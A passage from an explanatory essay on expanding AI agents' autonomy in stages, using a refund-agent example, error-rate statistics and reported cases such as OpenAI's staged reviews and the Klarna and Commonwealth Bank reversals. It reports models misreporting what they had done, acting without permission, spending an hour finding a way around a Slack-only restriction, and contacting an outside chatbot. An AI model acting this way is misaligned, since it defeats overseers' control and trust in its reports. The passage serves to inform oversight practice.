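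The employee's catch rate does not appear in this formula. A poor reviewer leaves the shop less certain about the agent but also prevents fewer losses, and the two effects cancel out. A good result therefore means only that this particular check isn't worth its cost. The agent may still be making mistakes that a better check would find. For an action that could cost £20,000, the shop would do better to reduce the possible loss, for example by holding payments, than to wait nine years for a convincing record. (The formula also leaves out harm to anyone other than the shop.)

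### How a good record can mislead

All these calculations assume that future runs will resemble past ones. A new model can break that assumption even if it is more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October debut. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. A customer with a year of clean runs on the previous model would have had no warning of either problem.

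New tools and harder tasks can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit in their isolated environment, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way to publish them on a public code-sharing site. A record of five-minute jobs contains no run in which an agent had an hour to look for a way around a restriction.

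Failures may also depend on one another. If the refund agent works in batches of ten and one misread rule spoils a whole batch, 300 refunds amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Tests of each agent alone also cannot always predict how agents will behave together, and group size can change the outcome, as Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

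People adapt to an agent that has done well. Reviewers may read less carefully, which lowers d without showing up in the record, and users may assign vaguer or harder jobs. Customers may learn which stories win a refund, as they did with Claudius. The record also reflects the supervisor's work. If the employee refused five bad refunds last month, no money was lost, but the manager should still count five failures when deciding whether the agent can work without that employee.

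Finally, a high success rate can hide the risk of rare, large losses. Suppose an agent saves £5 on each task, but one task in 1,000 causes a loss of £20,000. The company loses about £15 per task on average. Yet there is a 74% chance that the first 300 tasks contain no such loss, in which case the record shows only a saving of £1,500.

### Widening autonomy in stages

A company can limit the risk of relying on an uncertain record by reducing supervision gradually and deciding beforehand what would justify each step. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early guide for AI developers, recommended a similar approach for whole models, in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and are ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

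The shop's plan for refunds of up to £50 might look like this. The numbers are examples, and a company with more at stake would choose stricter ones.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without effect | The employee decides every refund as before. The agent records what it would have paid. | 300 proposals with no serious error | None, since the agent pays nothing |
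| Approval of each action | The agent proposes a refund and the employee allows or refuses it. | 600 proposals with no serious error, while the employee catches at least 80% of planted errors | A new model, tool or refund policy sends the agent back to the trial. |
| Sampled review | The agent pays, and the employee checks a random 10% afterwards. | 300 sampled refunds with no serious error | One payment to the wrong person, or minor errors in more than 2% of the sample |
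| Review of exceptions | The employee checks refunds that break a rule, worry the automated reviewer or lead to a complaint, plus a few at random. | None | The same as for sampled review, or a random check that finds a serious error the other checks missed |

The trial costs little and tests both the employee and the agent, since either may be wrong when they disagree. However, it can't show how the agent's actions would change the situation, for example if customers discover that the agent is generous. Having a person approve each action starts to show these effects while that person can still prevent the loss.

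Once the shop moves to sampled review, it learns more slowly. At 200 refunds a week, a 10% sample takes 15 weeks to reach 300 checks. The other 2,700 refunds from those weeks are evidence only about failures that someone would notice without a check. The last stage keeps a few random checks for the same reason, since a company that reviews only the cases its rules flag as exceptions cannot find the failures those rules miss.

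The company also has to decide how to count runs after a failure. If it restarts from zero each time, it will eventually promote almost any agent. An agent that makes a serious error once in 100 runs will take about 1,900 runs on average to produce 300 clean runs in a row, which takes this company less than ten weeks. Earlier failures should stay in the total unless the company has fixed their cause. If it has, it can treat the agent as new and repeat the trial.

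Conditions can also be too strict. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing a test that requires 300 clean runs. If every trivial mistake also sent the agent back a stage, the shop would continue supervision that prevented little. Setting separate conditions for serious and minor errors avoids this. Writing the conditions down beforehand also makes it harder for a manager to explain away a failure after the shop has come to rely on the agent.

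### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI applies a version of this approach to its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

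| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | What OpenAI examines before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break the isolation, so that staff can find its weaknesses. |
| Staff use | On real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring | Whether the model gets around restrictions, how easy it is to monitor, and how it behaves in replays of past coding work |
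| Release | With customers, on a much wider range of tasks | Alignment, filters and investigations after the event | Further safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and alerts from staff use |

OpenAI describes the move from research to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then affect the systems the company runs on. It therefore changes the protections along with the permissions. A clean record in the isolated research environment would be weak evidence that the model is safe for staff use, since isolation may have prevented the failures that matter in staff use.

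OpenAI also has ways to tighten control again quickly. On 20 September, a monitor detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after a person orders it to. OpenAI has now also set its monitoring to stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet.

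The company that sells the models still makes the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was good news, but that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. The cancelled release is some evidence that the reviews can lead to a costly decision, but outsiders can't tell how many models passed when they should have failed.

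When failures are too rare to measure, reviewers need more than a count of clean runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. A safety case for the refund agent could combine its record with the payment cap, the one-hour hold and the results of tests with planted errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

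### Organisations that took work back

OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model after the model took several unwanted actions. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt people less.

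On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access had resumed "several weeks" earlier. It did not give the number of runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. A day later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity test. The earlier report covered staff use, so it was no evidence about the risk of a break-in during such a test.

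Two well-known reversals in customer service involved simpler systems than most agents, but they show how the wrong measure can make a record look good. Gizmodo reported that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch. Klarna also put the chatbot's work at the equivalent of 700 human agents. The company stopped hiring for more than a year, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

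In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. The share of conversations a chatbot handles measures volume, and a customer who gives up counts the same as one who gets an answer. Klarna did not publish a figure for the fall in quality.

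The reversal was also smaller than many headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the new scheme had only two freelance agents at the time, and that a spokesperson still described the company as "AI-first". Less than two weeks later, Siemiatkowski clarified that Klarna was not backing away from AI in customer service, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna seems to have kept the chatbot for most work and restored a way to reach a person.

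In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. As evidence, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed its decision within weeks. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the bank had conceded that calls had risen.

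Both claims about the calls could be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. How many people a bank needs depends on how many calls remain and how long they take, so it can't be worked out from the number of calls the bot answers alone.

In August, the bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees stay, move to another job in the bank or take redundancy. The bank could reverse the decision easily because it still had people who knew the work, whereas Klarna had let its workforce shrink from 3,800 to 2,000 and had to recruit. An organisation that plans to move an agent back a stage if something goes wrong needs to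 keep enough staff to do so.

### The case for moving faster

Supervision can cost more than the failures it prevents. If an agent issues 200 refunds a week, each for £50, checking them at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. Over the 150 weeks needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the checks take 1,000 hours and cost £20,000 at £20 an hour. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about three of those 30,000 refunds will be failures. Even a reviewer who caught all three would have to prevent a loss of nearly £7,000 each time to justify the expense, and a £50 refund can't cause a loss that large.

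People make mistakes too, so a company should not require perfection from an agent that takes over their work. If employees get 2% of refunds seriously wrong, about 150 properly checked runs without a serious error are enough to suggest that the agent does better. Keeping people in charge can even be less safe. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, so a company that waited years for more evidence before using the reviewer might rely on a weaker check in the meantime.

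Delay can also do harm. If employees approve refunds only on weekdays, a customer who complains on Friday evening waits until Monday for the money. A patient waiting for an insurer to approve treatment may suffer greater harm. Delaying deployment also postpones the discovery of failures that tests miss. OpenAI therefore favours starting limited use early, though it also earns money from wider use.

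A supplier can also gather evidence much faster than any one customer. If its customers together complete a million runs a day, they reach 30,000 in about 43 minutes. If the supplier published failure rates for each model, type of task and set of permissions, a small shop could start with a useful estimate instead of waiting three years for its own. The shop would still need a trial, because the supplier's data would not include the shop's refund rules and passwords.

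An agent with the same average error rate as an employee can still be riskier, because one employee's mistakes are usually scattered, while an agent may misread a rule and make the same mistake with every customer that night. If the shop caps the agent's total refunds at, say, £500 a day, a bad night can cost no more than that, and the manager can give the agent more autonomy after weeks of good work instead of years.
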